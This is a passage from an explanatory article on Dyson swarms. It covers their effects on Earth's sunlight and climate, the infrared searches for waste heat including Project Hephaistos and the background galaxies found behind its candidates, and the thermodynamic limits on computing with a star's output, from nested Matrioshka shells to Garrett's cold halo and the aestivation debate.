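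The best reply is to mine less. Lifting enough iron for a single film 0.001 mm thick would take about 3 × 10^27 joules, and Mercury could shed the resulting heat in 22 years at 1,000 K. Builders could also mine the asteroids, which are spread out, have weak gravity and together have far more surface for their mass than Mercury. Both approaches need very light machinery, since the whole asteroid belt contains less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass.

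### Sunlight for the Earth

A complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit would end daylight on Earth unless it left a gap. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output. The gap would have to let out more than that, because the Sun is a wide disc and light from every part of it has to reach the Earth. At Mercury's distance the gap would be about 430,000 km in radius, or roughly one part in 70,000 of the sphere, so the swarm would lose little power. The gap would also have to follow the Earth while the collectors moved through it on faster orbits. Each collector could turn edge-on as it crossed, but life on Earth would then depend on the collectors turning correctly.

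If the swarm had no gap to let sunlight through to the Earth, the planet would still receive about the same power, because the swarm would have to give off as much as it absorbed. The Earth would therefore not freeze, but the power would arrive as infrared, which plants cannot use for photosynthesis.

A swarm outside the Earth's orbit would not block the Earth's sunlight, but it would overheat the planet. At Dyson's distance, a complete layer at 277 K would radiate inwards as well as outwards, adding 336 watts to every square metre of the Earth's surface. The Earth now absorbs an average of 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. To emit as much energy as it received from both sources, the planet would have to radiate at 317 K instead of 255 K, a rise of about 60 °C before any feedbacks. To prevent this, the collectors would need inner faces that absorb sunlight but emit very little infrared.

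### How much of the light makes a Type II civilisation

On the continuous scale, Type II begins at 10^26 watts, which is 26% of the Sun's output. A randomly arranged swarm would catch that much if its collectors had a total area about 0.3 times that of the sphere, a tenth of the area needed to catch 95%. A civilisation with such a swarm would have a K of 2.00, but it would be only a quarter of the way to Type II if the type is defined as using all of a star's light.

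The rating also depends on whether it counts the sunlight caught or the electricity produced from it. At Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiency of one third, producing 10^26 watts of electricity means catching 79% of the Sun's light, which takes about five times as many collectors as catching 10^26 watts of light. A swarm that caught all the Sun's light would produce only 1.3 × 10^26 watts at that efficiency, for a K of 2.01, compared with 2.06 if the light is counted. The difference in K is small, but the distinction matters because only the electricity can run computers.

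## Searches for stars and galaxies with Type II or Type III waste heat

A Dyson swarm has to give off as much energy as it catches, so its star would look too dim in visible light and the system would glow too brightly in the infrared, with the extra heat matching the missing light. Astronomers have looked for this combination in infrared satellite data since the 1980s and have found no convincing case.

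### The infrared signature

Searchers describe a swarm by the temperature of its waste heat and by the fraction of the star's light that it turns into that heat, written γ. Wright, Griffith and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II*, place γ in a fuller energy budget:

α + ε = γ + ν

As fractions of the star's output, α is the starlight collected, ε is energy from other sources such as fusion, and ν is energy that leaves in forms other than heat, such as radio beams. For a civilisation that runs on starlight and sheds nearly all of it as heat, γ is about equal to α. A civilisation could instead get about one Sun's output by feeding a Jupiter's mass of material into a spinning black hole over five billion years. Its waste heat would still be detectable, even though its star would not look dim.

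If the star and the swarm both radiate like ideal black surfaces, at temperatures T* and T, the swarm multiplies the system's brightness at wavelength λ by

1 − γ + γ × (T*/T)^4 × (e^(b/λT*) − 1) / (e^(b/λT) − 1)

where b is 14,388 micrometre-kelvins. For a star like the Sun and a swarm at 300 K, this gives:

| Starlight turned into heat (γ) | Visible light | At 12 micrometres | At 22 micrometres |
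|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% of normal | 7 times normal | 22 times normal |
| 10% | 90% of normal | 60 times normal | 210 times normal |
| 90% | 10% of normal | 530 times normal | 1,900 times normal |

A star that is 60 times too bright in the infrared is much easier to notice than one that is 10% too dim. But dust also makes stars brighter in the infrared, because it absorbs starlight and re-emits it as heat. It surrounds many young stars, dying stars and stars whose planets have collided. Some dust can be identified because it emits or absorbs strongly at particular wavelengths, whereas searchers expect a swarm to have a smooth spectrum.

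### Carrigan's search with IRAS

The satellite IRAS scanned 96% of the sky in 1983 and recorded about 250,000 infrared sources. Several teams searched its catalogue for swarms, including one in 2000 that Kardashev belonged to. Most estimated temperatures from the satellite's four broad filters, which can make a dusty star look like a source with a smooth spectrum. In *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres*, the physicist Richard Carrigan instead used spectra, which were available for about 11,000 of the sources.

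Carrigan kept sources between 100 and 600 K and discarded known objects and spectra with signs of dust, which left 65. He then dropped 43 whose spectra fitted a smooth curve poorly, and a few more for other reasons, leaving 16. Only three fitted well. Astronomers had already classified the best fit, at 376 K, as a carbon star, a type of old, dusty giant. The source would be about 140 light years away if it were as luminous as the Sun, but a giant 6,400 light years away would look equally bright.

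Carrigan estimated that the spectrometer could detect a complete swarm with the Sun's luminosity out to about 1,000 light years, a region with a million Sun-like stars. He later wrote in *Starry Messages* (2010) that this region held "at most only a few lackluster candidates". Even if all 16 were real swarms within it, only about one Sun-like star in 60,000 would have one. The 43 poor fits could still include swarms that the data were too noisy to confirm, and also counting them raises the limit to about one in 17,000.

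Other astronomers searched for partial swarms around 365 Sun-like stars within 82 light years and found that none was likely to have one, according to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (2014). For some nearby stars, the limit on γ was as low as 1%.

### Whole galaxies

The stars in a distant galaxy blur together, so γ describes their combined light. A value of 50% could mean that swarms cover half of every star, or that they completely cover the stars that supply half the light.

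In 1999 the American astronomer James Annis searched for galaxies in which a civilisation might be blocking much of the starlight. Galaxies that rotate faster usually contain more stars and shine more brightly, so he looked for galaxies too faint for their rotation speed. Wright and colleagues estimate that his search could detect a galaxy only if more than 75% of its starlight was blocked. They also note that his sample would have excluded almost fully covered galaxies, because it included only those whose rotation astronomers had measured in visible light.

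Wright and colleagues searched for waste heat using NASA's WISE satellite, which mapped the whole sky in the infrared in 2010. They first found that Type III civilisations, as Kardashev defined them, are very rare in the nearby universe. In 2015 Roger Griffith, Wright and others reported on about 100,000 galaxies. None appeared to turn more than 85% of its starlight into heat at the temperatures WISE could detect. About 50 gave off enough infrared light to be turning more than 50% of their starlight into heat, but dust warmed by young stars can also produce that much infrared.

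When a survey of N objects finds none of a given kind, the upper limit on the fraction of such objects is about 3/N at 95% confidence. Here that means fewer than one galaxy in 33,000, assuming every case in the survey would have been identified. The limit does not cover every Type III civilisation on the continuous scale. One that used a tenth of the Milky Way's starlight would have about 4 × 10^36 watts and a K of 3.06, yet its galaxy could be mistaken for an ordinary dusty one.

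### Project Hephaistos

Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, combines WISE data with data from Gaia, a European satellite that has measured the distances of more than a billion stars. Knowing a star's distance lets astronomers work out its true luminosity and spot missing or extra light.

In *Project Hephaistos I*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2022) counted the stars whose colours were compatible with a swarm. The table gives their upper limits for swarms at 300 K.

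| Distance searched | Stars | γ of 10% or more | γ of 50% or more | γ of 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 330 light years | 266,000 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 56,000 |
| 980 light years | 5.2 million | 1 in 21 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 16,300 light years | 290 million | 1 in 6 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 1,200 |

The limits weaken with distance mainly because WISE cannot detect some faint stars that Gaia can. They also count every dusty star with the right colours. Within 330 light years, only five objects were compatible with a 90% swarm. All five lie in clouds of gas and dust and are probably young stars much farther away than the early Gaia distances suggested.

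The next study, *Project Hephaistos II* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024), looked for individual candidates. It started with about five million stars within 980 light years and kept the 320,000 that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres. It compared each with 220,745 models of stars with swarms at 100 to 700 K and a γ of at least 10%. About 11,000 stars matched a model to within roughly 20% in brightness.

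A neural network trained on 960 images then removed about half of the candidates because they appeared to lie in dusty clouds. Further tests for young stars, unreliable distances and weak signals left 368. The team inspected their images by eye and rejected 328 because light from a neighbouring object had blended with the star's, and another 33 because the images were irregular or cloudy. The remaining seven were all M dwarfs, small red stars much dimmer than the Sun.

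### Galaxies behind the stars

WISE blurs a point of light over about 6 arcseconds at a wavelength of 12 micrometres and about 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A star and a galaxy almost directly behind it therefore merge in WISE's images.

Within weeks, Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024) reported radio sources close to three of the seven candidates in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*. M dwarfs seldom produce steady radio emission that strong, but galaxies with a feeding black hole at the centre often do. The astronomers suspected hot dust-obscured galaxies, in which thick dust hides the black hole's surroundings in visible light and glows brightly in the infrared. They used sharper radio images to confirm one case, a galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star, in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source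 associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (2025).

Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) settled two more candidates, D and E. *Project Hephaistos IV* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports a galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each star. The stars supply about 80% of the combined light at 5.6 micrometres, but only 2% and 10% at 15 micrometres. A swarm at the temperatures fitted earlier would span less than a hundredth of an arcsecond, too small to appear as a separate object. Wherever the team could measure a star's own light, it matched that of an ordinary M dwarf.

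Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked older images of the rest and of three candidates the project added later. They mainly tested whether the infrared glow was centred on the star.

| Candidate | Fitted temperature | Fitted γ | Evidence for a background galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 138 K | 8% | Suggestive: a radio source about 1 arcsecond away |
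| B | 275 K | 6% | Strong: the infrared glow is centred near a radio source, not on the star |
| C | 187 K | 14% | Strong: the glow is centred on a faint object, probably a galaxy |
| D | 178 K | 16% | Confirmed with JWST |
| E | 180 K | 8% | Confirmed with JWST |
| F | 137 K | 3% | None found |
| G | 100 K | 13% | Confirmed by radio |
| H, J | – | – | Ambiguous: faint objects nearby, but not where the glow is centred |
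| I | – | – | None found |

F is the only one of the original seven candidates without a likely explanation, and among all ten only F and I lack one. Neither is a strong candidate. Before the JWST results, Ren and colleagues had listed D, E, F and I as showing no clear sign of contamination, but D and E turned out to have galaxies behind them. F's fitted γ of 3% is also below the 10% that the search was designed to find. JWST's current programme does not include F or I.

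The Hephaistos team had considered chance alignments and expected them to affect only a few candidates. They estimated that about 12 stars in a million have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. They applied this rate only to the stars that WISE had detected at both wavelengths, which gives at most about four cases. But a galaxy behind a faint star can be the reason WISE detected anything there. Applying the same rate to all five million stars gives about 60. Zackrisson and colleagues explain that this is too high because other steps in the search would have removed many of those galaxies.

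It is still unclear whether hot dust-obscured galaxies are common enough to explain all the candidates. Explaining the original seven would require at least 0.5 of these galaxies per square degree of sky, while a published count found 0.03. But that count covered brighter galaxies than most of the ones needed to explain the candidates, and fainter ones are more numerous. Other types of galaxy can also explain some candidates, since the galaxy behind candidate E looks more like one that is rapidly forming stars.

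### What the null results leave open

Project Hephaistos does not show that fewer than one star in a million has a swarm. Six of the seven original candidates only just passed the test for signal strength at 22 micrometres, so the search would have missed similar excesses around fainter stars. It also excluded variable stars and stars in crowded fields, and it could not find stars too completely covered for Gaia to detect. The limits from 2022 are a safer basis for estimating how common swarms are.

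Those limits allow for many civilisations. If one star in 56,000 had a nearly complete swarm, a galaxy of a hundred billion stars would contain 1.8 million such swarms. The result for galaxies is more restrictive because a single civilisation could transform its galaxy by spreading throughout it. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 argued from the ease of such expansion that humanity is alone. A civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the Milky Way in a million years, yet nobody has found traces of visitors. *The Search for Technosignatures* rejects the argument because people have barely looked for such traces. That objection does not apply to the galaxy surveys, which do not depend on anyone having come here, but they exclude only civilisations that use most of their galaxy's light.

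One explanation for the lack of swarms is that technological civilisations are rare. Another is that they seldom grow to this size, perhaps because they learn to need less energy. The searches cannot separate these possibilities, because the fraction of stars with a visible swarm is a product:

f = c × g × t

Here c is the fraction of stars where a technological civilisation has ever arisen, g is the fraction of those civilisations that built a nearly complete swarm, and t is the chance that such a swarm is still working. If c is one in a thousand, then g × t must be below about one in 56 to satisfy the 2022 limit. If c is one in a million, the survey would probably have found nothing even if every civilisation had built a swarm that still works. A low t is also plausible, since Lacki's work suggests that an abandoned swarm would grind itself to dust.

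The search results cast some doubt on Kardashev's forecast of Type II within a few thousand years. If civilisations were common, usually kept growing at 1% a year and had swarms that lasted, many nearby stars should have the infrared excess that astronomers have failed to find. At least one of those assumptions must be wrong, unless the swarms are outside the range of the searches.

Garrett (2026) points out in *Slysh haloes* that nearly all searches have covered only about 100 to 600 K, so they would miss computers that run much colder. They are also insensitive to civilisations that use less energy. Turning 10% of the Sun's output into heat corresponds to a Kardashev rating of 1.96. A civilisation rated 1.5 would use 10^21 watts, or one part in 380,000 of the Sun's output, and at 300 K it would brighten its star by less than 0.2% at 12 micrometres. Civilisations could therefore commonly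 pass Type I and stop well short of Type II without any of these surveys detecting them.

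## A computer powered by the whole Sun

A swarm that caught all the Sun's light would have 3.8 × 10^26 watts for computing. The amount of computing it could do with that power depends on the efficiency of its hardware and the temperature of its radiators. Robert Bradbury proposed nested shells in the 1990s. The astronomer Jason Wright later found that a single shell does as well, and that a small, hot one makes the best use of material. Michael Garrett argues for putting the computers far beyond Neptune, where it is cold.

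### Bradbury's nested shells

Bradbury, an American futurist, called his design a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls. Boing Boing's *A computer the size of a star would nest Dyson spheres* dates the idea to 1997 and describes how it would work. The innermost shell runs nearly as hot as the star. Each shell after that computes with the waste heat of the one inside it, out to a last shell almost as cold as interstellar space. No known material stays solid near the 5,772 K of the Sun's surface, so a real inner shell would have to be much cooler.

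Bradbury put the capacity at 10^42 operations per second. Gurses traces this to a single division:

10^26 W / 10^-16 J = 10^42 per second

The power is about a quarter of the Sun's output. The energy per operation, 10^-16 joules, comes from rod logic, the engineer Eric Drexler's design for a mechanical computer in which molecular rods slide to block or free one another. Nobody has built one. Each operation is a whole processor instruction, which changes many bits, and uses about 35,000 times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit at 300 K.

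The estimate includes the star's power only once, so it would be the same for a single shell as for nested shells.

### The maximum rate for one shell

Wright calculated the most computing any shell could do with a star's light, whatever hardware it used. The calculation tracks entropy, a measure of disorder. A body at temperature T that gives up a small amount of heat Q also gives up entropy Q/T, so heat from a colder body carries more entropy per joule. Erasing a bit moves k ln 2 of entropy out of the memory. Carrying that entropy away at temperature T takes kT ln 2 of heat, the Landauer limit. A computer can therefore erase bits only as fast as its radiators remove the entropy.

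For the light from a black surface, the entropy is a third larger than power divided by temperature. To see why, start with a very cold radiator of area A and warm it in small steps. At temperature T it emits AσT^4, so a further step dT adds 4AσT^3 dT to the power. Dividing by T gives the entropy that this extra power carries, 4AσT^2 dT. Adding up the steps from zero to T gives a total of

(4/3)AσT^3 = (4/3) × P/T

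The early steps happened while the radiator was colder, so they carried more entropy per joule and raised the average. A computer that released all its heat at the final temperature, using kT ln 2 for each bit, would not get this extra entropy. To get it, some of the computer's operations would have to put their heat into the parts of the radiation that behave as if they were colder than the surface. Wright had left the factor out of his 2020 review of Dyson spheres.

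Now take a shell that absorbs the star's whole output L. In a steady state it also emits L. The light arrives with entropy (4/3)L/T*, where T* is the star's temperature, and leaves with (4/3)L/T, where T is the shell's. The computers can supply the difference. Dividing it by k ln 2 gives the number of bits they can erase each second:

r = (4/3) × L/(k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T*)

or, rearranged,

r = (4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

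The last bracket is the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of heat that any engine running between those two temperatures can turn into work.

For a shell at 300 K, kT ln 2 is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules. Dividing the Sun's output by this gives 1.33 × 10^47 bit erasures per second. Multiplying by 4/3 and by the Carnot factor of 0.948 gives about 1.7 × 10^47. Without the factor of 4/3, the result would be 1.3 × 10^47. A reversible computer could perform more logical steps than this, but the formula would still limit how fast it corrected errors and cleared memory.

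The builders can choose the shell's temperature only by choosing its size. A shell that emits the Sun's whole output from its outer face settles at

T = T* × √(R*/R)

where R* is the Sun's radius and R the shell's.

| Shell temperature | Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Area (300 K shell = 1) | Bit erasures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 | 0.008 | 4.4 × 10^46 |
| 600 K | 0.43 | 0.06 | 8.0 × 10^46 |
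| 300 K | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 × 10^47 |
| 150 K | 6.9 | 16 | 3.5 × 10^47 |
| 10 K | 1,550 | 810,000 | 5.3 × 10^48 |

Halving the shell's temperature roughly doubles the computing rate but requires 16 times the area. If the shell's mass is proportional to its area, 16 times the mass gives only about twice the computing rate, and doubling the mass raises the rate by about 19%.

Builders with too little material to catch most of the star's light would get the most computing by placing it as close to the star as it can survive. Collectors farther out would be colder and so compute more with each joule, but they would catch far fewer joules. The best distance for a small computing satellite is about 1.8 solar radii from the Sun's centre, according to Wright's formula. The satellite would be hotter than 4,000 K there, so in practice the melting point of the hardware would set the distance.

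One idealisation behind these figures is that no heat flows back inwards. The inner face of a real shell would also radiate heat, warming the Sun and any shells inside it. Wright avoids this by assuming the shells are lined with optical circulators, which send light along different paths depending on its direction of travel. Engineers use small ones in fibre-optic equipment, but nobody has tried to use them on anything like this scale. For a single shell, Wright estimates that heat falling back on the star would change the rate by a few per cent at most.

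### When nesting helps

Suppose a second shell at temperature T1 sits inside an outer shell at T2. The inner shell works between T* and T1, and the outer one between T1 and T2. Leaving out the constants they share, their rates add up to

(1/T1 − 1/T*) + (1/T2 − 1/T1) = 1/T2 − 1/T*

The total rate of erasure does not depend on the inner shell's temperature. With shells at 1,000 K and 300 K, the inner one could erase 4.4 × 10^46 bits a second and the outer one 1.24 × 10^47. Together they could erase 1.7 × 10^47 bits a second, the same as the outer shell alone.

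With less than ideal engines, adding an inner shell reduces how many bits can be erased each second. An engine reaches Carnot's efficiency only by running infinitely slowly. A common estimate for an engine at full power is 1 − √(T/T*). With that formula, the single shell at 300 K erases 1.4 × 10^47 bits a second and the pair erases only 1.1 × 10^47, because the outer shell then runs on much cooler heat from the inner shell instead of direct sunlight.

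The result changes for hardware far above the Landauer limit, such as present chips or Bradbury's rod logic. If an operation uses a fixed amount of electricity whatever the temperature, the goal is to generate as much electricity as possible, and nested shells can generate it from the same heat more than once. Taking the Sun as 6,000 K for round numbers, as Wright does, a single shell at 300 K can turn at most 95% of the Sun's output into electricity. With two shells, the inner one at 1,000 K can convert up to 83%. Its computers turn that electricity back into heat, so the Sun's full output still reaches the outer shell, which at 300 K can convert up to 70% of it. The total of 153% can exceed 100% because the same energy is converted to electricity twice.

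Wright finds that five shells, from 1,000 K down to 10 K, could supply 3.6 times the Sun's output in this way. Even an unlimited number of shells between those temperatures would supply only 5.4 times. Boing Boing's claim that more shells mean less wasted energy holds for inefficient hardware but not at the physical limit.

Adding an inner shell at 1,000 K to a 300 K shell would increase the total area by less than 1% and the electricity supply by about 60%. But the inner shell's chips would have to work at 1,000 K, which is far too hot for silicon, and refrigerating them would use up electricity. Adding a 100 K shell outside the 300 K shell instead would give a similar gain without exposing chips to such heat, but it would need 81 times the area of the 300 K shell. A Matrioshka brain therefore makes most sense for hardware that wastes energy but tolerates great heat.

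### Garrett's cold halo

In August 2026, Garrett proposed the opposite arrangement, a sparse cloud of cold computers called a "Slysh halo". Around the Sun, it would stretch from roughly 100 times the Earth's distance, where the computers would be at about 28 K, to 3,000 times, where they would be at about 5 K. Neptune is at 30 times the Earth's distance. The name honours V. I. Slysh, who argued in 1985 that efficient swarms would run cold and suggested looking for their faint infrared and microwave glow.

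Erasing a bit at 10 K takes a thirtieth of the energy it takes at 300 K. Refrigerating a computer to 10 K near the Earth would cancel the saving, but far from the Sun a computer would reach that temperature without a refrigerator. Some superconductors, which carry current without resistance, would also work without refrigeration at nine times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Niobium, a metal often used for superconducting circuits, would do so only beyond about 900 times that distance.

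At 550 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight provides only about five milliwatts per square metre. Garrett shows that this is less of a problem than it seems. A thin panel at its natural temperature radiates exactly as much power as it absorbs, so the large sheet that a cold computer needs as a radiator can also collect enough sunlight to power it.

The difficulty is the size of that sheet. By the radiation law, shedding a given power at 10 K instead of 300 K takes (300/10)^4, or 810,000, times the area. A complete shell at 10 K would cover

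3.8 × 10^26 / (5.67 × 10^-8 × 10^4) = 6.8 × 10^29 m²

A shell radiating the Sun's full output at 10 K would weigh 6.8 × 10^26 kg, or about 113 times as much as Earth, if it were made of film weighing one gram per square metre. A 300 K shell made of the same film would weigh slightly less than Ceres, the largest asteroid.

One gram per square metre is also optimistic. Sunlight pushes on the film, and Garrett calculates that a sheet lighter than about 1.5 grams per square metre would leave the solar system if unfurled from a body on a circular orbit. Film between about 0.8 and 1.5 grams could stay in orbit only if placed carefully, and lighter film could not stay in any orbit. Garrett assumes 5 grams, comparable with present solar sails. At that weight, the 10 K shell would have the mass of about 570 Earths, more than all the planets together. A swarm of flat panels that radiated from both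 faces would need half that mass.

Garrett therefore expects a halo to use only a small share of its star's light. The next table lists Garrett's masses for two-sided film at 12 K and 5 grams per square metre, and the maximum rate from Wright's formula.

| Power used | Film needed | Roughly equal to | Bit erasures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^13 W, humanity's present use | 4 × 10^13 kg | A fifth of Halley's Comet | 2 × 10^35 |
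| 7 × 10^19 W | 1.5 × 10^20 kg | A sixth of Ceres | 8 × 10^41 |
| 3.8 × 10^22 W, a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output | 8 × 10^22 kg | 1.3 Kuiper belts | 4 × 10^44 |
| 3.8 × 10^26 W, the Sun's whole output | 8 × 10^26 kg | 0.4 Jupiters | 4 × 10^48 |

The Kuiper belt is the ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune. Builders could easily mine small bodies like these, since material can escape them at launch speeds of metres per second. The masses include only the film, not the computers or any supporting structure.

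Such a halo would outshine its star at wavelengths just under a millimetre, where stars emit very little. *If Alien Civilizations Use Hyper-Efficient Computers, They Will Have A Distinct Energy* (Koberlein, 2026) describes the halo's waste heat as faint compared with its star, which is true of the total across all wavelengths. By Garrett's figures, a 12 K halo using a hundred-thousandth of the light of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, would be about fifty times as bright as the star at 0.85 mm. Existing surveys of dust around nearby stars are in principle sensitive enough to reveal a halo of 7 × 10^19 watts at 33 light years, but Garrett has not yet published the star-by-star analysis needed to search them for halos.

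### Whether mass or energy is scarce

Garrett and Wright agree on the physics. At the Landauer limit, a swarm at 10 K erases 32 times as many bits per joule as one at 300 K, but the warmer swarm erases about 26,000 times as many bits per second for each square metre of film. Wright's hot design therefore suits a civilisation short of material, while Garrett's cold design suits one short of energy. Garrett thinks energy matters more to a civilisation that lasts for billions of years, because the film has to be built only once while the energy savings accumulate, but grants that nobody can know in advance which shortage would apply.

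A halo that lets nearly all its star's light go by is not short of energy, however. A swarm at 300 K could match the computing rate of the halo in the table that uses a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output. The swarm would have to catch 0.26% of the sunlight, but it would need only 1/15,000 as much film, and the extra light it used would otherwise escape into space. Saving energy makes sense when the fuel is stored or when a swarm already catches all the available light, but neither is true of a sparse halo around the Sun.

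Garrett's argument is stronger for red dwarfs. A complete 12 K swarm around a dim one, with 0.15% of the Sun's output, would need only a fifth of an Earth mass of film, so its builders could run out of light before they ran out of material. Such a star also shines for around a trillion years.

The saving also depends on hardware that runs close to the Landauer limit. That limit falls with temperature, but it is a tiny part of the energy today's chips use. Cold might help these chips in other ways, for example by lowering the resistance of their wires, but it wouldn't automatically make them 30 times more efficient at 10 K. Superconducting logic is a better reason for moving outwards, because it needs the cold to work.

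In a 2020 remark that Gurses quotes, Wright thought that sphere temperatures close to that of the sky seemed impractical "unless their only purpose is to be cold". Space contains the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the hot early universe and now at 2.7 K, and a radiator must be warmer than that to lose heat to the sky. Gurses calculates that a sphere at 3 K would need a radius of about a quarter of a light year to shed 10^26 watts.

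### Waiting for a colder universe

The background cools as the universe expands, so a civilisation could get colder radiators by waiting. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the background will reach a final temperature of 2.7 × 10^-30 K after about 1.4 trillion years. The accelerating expansion produces a faint radiation that keeps the temperature from falling further. Without this minimum, it would always be better to wait longer, and a civilisation following this reasoning would never compute anything.

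At that temperature, a joule could erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can at the sky's present temperature. They calculate that converting the Earth's mass to energy then would power more computing than burning the whole observable universe would now. They suggest this might explain why nobody has seen any aliens. Advanced civilisations may have gathered their materials and gone dormant until the universe cools, as some animals aestivate, or sleep through a hot summer.

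The factor of 10^30 is an upper limit that a computer could not approach at any useful speed, because its own heat would keep it warmer than the sky. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation that fills a supercluster of galaxies and burns all its ordinary matter in 10^33 years, in case protons decay after that. Its computers would be at 7.6 millionths of a kelvin, about 360,000 times colder than the present sky. Running more slowly would let them get colder, but near 10^-30 K, radiating away the heat from a single erased bit would take 10^17 years.

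Dormancy would not suit a computer that runs on sunlight, because any light it didn't collect would be lost. But a star turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light during its life, so a dormant civilisation could let the stars burn and keep the remaining matter for later, if it had some way of converting that matter to energy.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel reject the argument for waiting in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). (Charles Bennett also worked on reversible computing.) Erasing a bit means moving one bit of disorder out of the memory, but they point out that this disorder does not have to go into the microwave background. Anything less disordered than its energy allows can absorb it.

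Take a hot body and a cold one. Heat flowing between them can drive an engine, and the engine can power a machine that erases bits and puts their entropy into the colder body. This can go on until both reach the same temperature. If their total entropy is S at the start and Smax at the end, the number of bits erased is

N = (Smax − S) / (k ln 2)

The temperature of the sky does not appear in the formula, so a civilisation gains nothing by waiting for the sky to cool. The present universe is full of matter far from equilibrium, which a civilisation could use to erase bits today without giving up a larger number of erasures later.

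Waiting would start to pay only when a civilisation had taken control of all the matter within reach and had used it until everything was at one temperature. The only difference left to exploit would then be between that matter and the sky. For matter with a constant heat capacity C at temperature TR, under a sky at temperature T, the number of bits is

N = C/(k ln 2) × (TR/T − 1 − ln(TR/T))

With the matter at 300 K, the last bracketed term is 94 under a 3 K sky and 992 under a 0.3 K sky, so a civilisation that waited for the colder sky could erase about ten times as many bits. If it started immediately, it would cool its matter to 3 K and could then erase very few additional bits, because the matter and the sky would cool together.

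Bennett and colleagues think a civilisation could delay even this moment. As long as some matter remained unclaimed, it could use that matter to build a large box around part of the background radiation and move its own disorder into the radiation inside. They caution that their model treats the background as an endless reservoir at a fixed temperature and leaves out other effects of an expanding universe.

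Their reply removes the reason for sleeping now, but some ways of computing now would still reduce how much a civilisation could compute later. One is burning stored fuel and radiating the heat into the open sky, where it cannot be recovered. A swarm around the Sun would not have this effect, because the Sun is already radiating its energy into the sky.

### The Sun's output with present computers

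El Capitan, a supercomputer in California, led the TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers through 2025. According to Gurses, it performed 1.81 × 10^18 floating-point operations per second on the list's benchmark while drawing 29.7 megawatts. A floating-point operation is one sum or product of two numbers with fractional parts, here stored as 64 bits each. That makes 6.1 × 10^10 operations per joule, so the Sun's output would support

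6.1 × 10^10 × 3.8 × 10^26 = 2.3 × 10^37 per second

or about 13 billion billion El Capitans. This assumes that all the sunlight becomes electricity. With collectors that convert a third of it, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, the figure falls to about 8 × 10^36.

The table applies the same division to other hardware. All the rows except the last two assume perfect conversion to electricity.

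| Hardware | What one step is | Energy per step | Steps per second from the whole Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 64-bit floating-point operation | 1.6 × 10^-11 J | 2.3 × 10^37 |
| Nvidia DGX H200, an AI server | 16-bit floating-point operation | 1.3 × 10^-12 J | 3.0 × 10^38 |
| Logic gate of 2023 | One switch | 6.5 × 10^-16 J | 5.9 × 10^41 |
| Drexler's rod logic | Processor instruction | 10^-16 J | 3.8 × 10^42 |
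| Physical limit at 300 K | Erasing one bit | 2.9 × 10^-21 J before the factor of 4/3 | 1.7 × 10^47 |
| Physical limit at 10 K | Erasing one bit | 9.6 × 10^-23 J before the factor of 4/3 | 5.3 × 10^48 |

The steps differ in size, so the factor of about seven billion between the first row and the limit at 300 K does not measure how much computers could improve. Gurses counts a 64-bit floating-point operation as at least 64 single-bit operations, one for each bit of the result. On that count, El Capitan uses about 90 million times the Landauer limit for each bit. Part of the excess comes from this low count, because the circuits that multiply two numbers switch many more than 64 gates. Moving data between chips and memory also takes energy.

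Better hardware would therefore matter far more than colder radiators. Cooling the shell from 300 K to 10 K raises the limit 32-fold but requires 810,000 times the area. A processor that used a thousandth of El Capitan's energy per operation would raise the Sun-powered rate a thousandfold with no extra collectors.

### Signal delay

A computer this large cannot act as a single fast machine, because no signal travels faster than light. The 300 K shell is 5.2 × 10^11 metres across, so a message from one side to the other takes

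5.2 × 10^11 / 3.0 × 10^8 = 1,700 seconds

or about half an hour. In that time a processor running at 3 gigahertz goes through five trillion cycles. Across the 10 K shell, which is 900 times as wide, the same message takes nearly 18 days. Each halving of the temperature doubles the rate of computing, but it also makes the delay four times as long.

Sandberg and colleagues note that how much such delays matter depends on the work. Millions of separate simulations could run side by side and hardly ever exchange a message. But a calculation in which every step needs results from the whole machine could take only one step in the time a signal takes to cross it, or about 50 steps a day on the 300 K shell. Google plans to cluster its AI satellites close together for the same reason, although the distances across the shell are hundreds of millions of times larger.

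Work that needs quick exchanges would have to stay within a small region, which strongly favours a warm shell. At the physical limit, a circular patch one light second across could erase 1.4 × 10^40 bits a second on the 300 K shell but only 5.6 × 10^35 on the 10 K shell, because cold film handles so little power per square metre.

Designers who most want to reduce signal delay have imagined a "Jupiter brain", a single solid computer the size of a planet. A signal could cross one as wide as Jupiter in just under half a second. But at 300 K its surface could radiate only 2.8 × 10^19 watts, so it could use no more than one part in 14 million of the Sun's output.

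## Scales that count efficiency instead of energy

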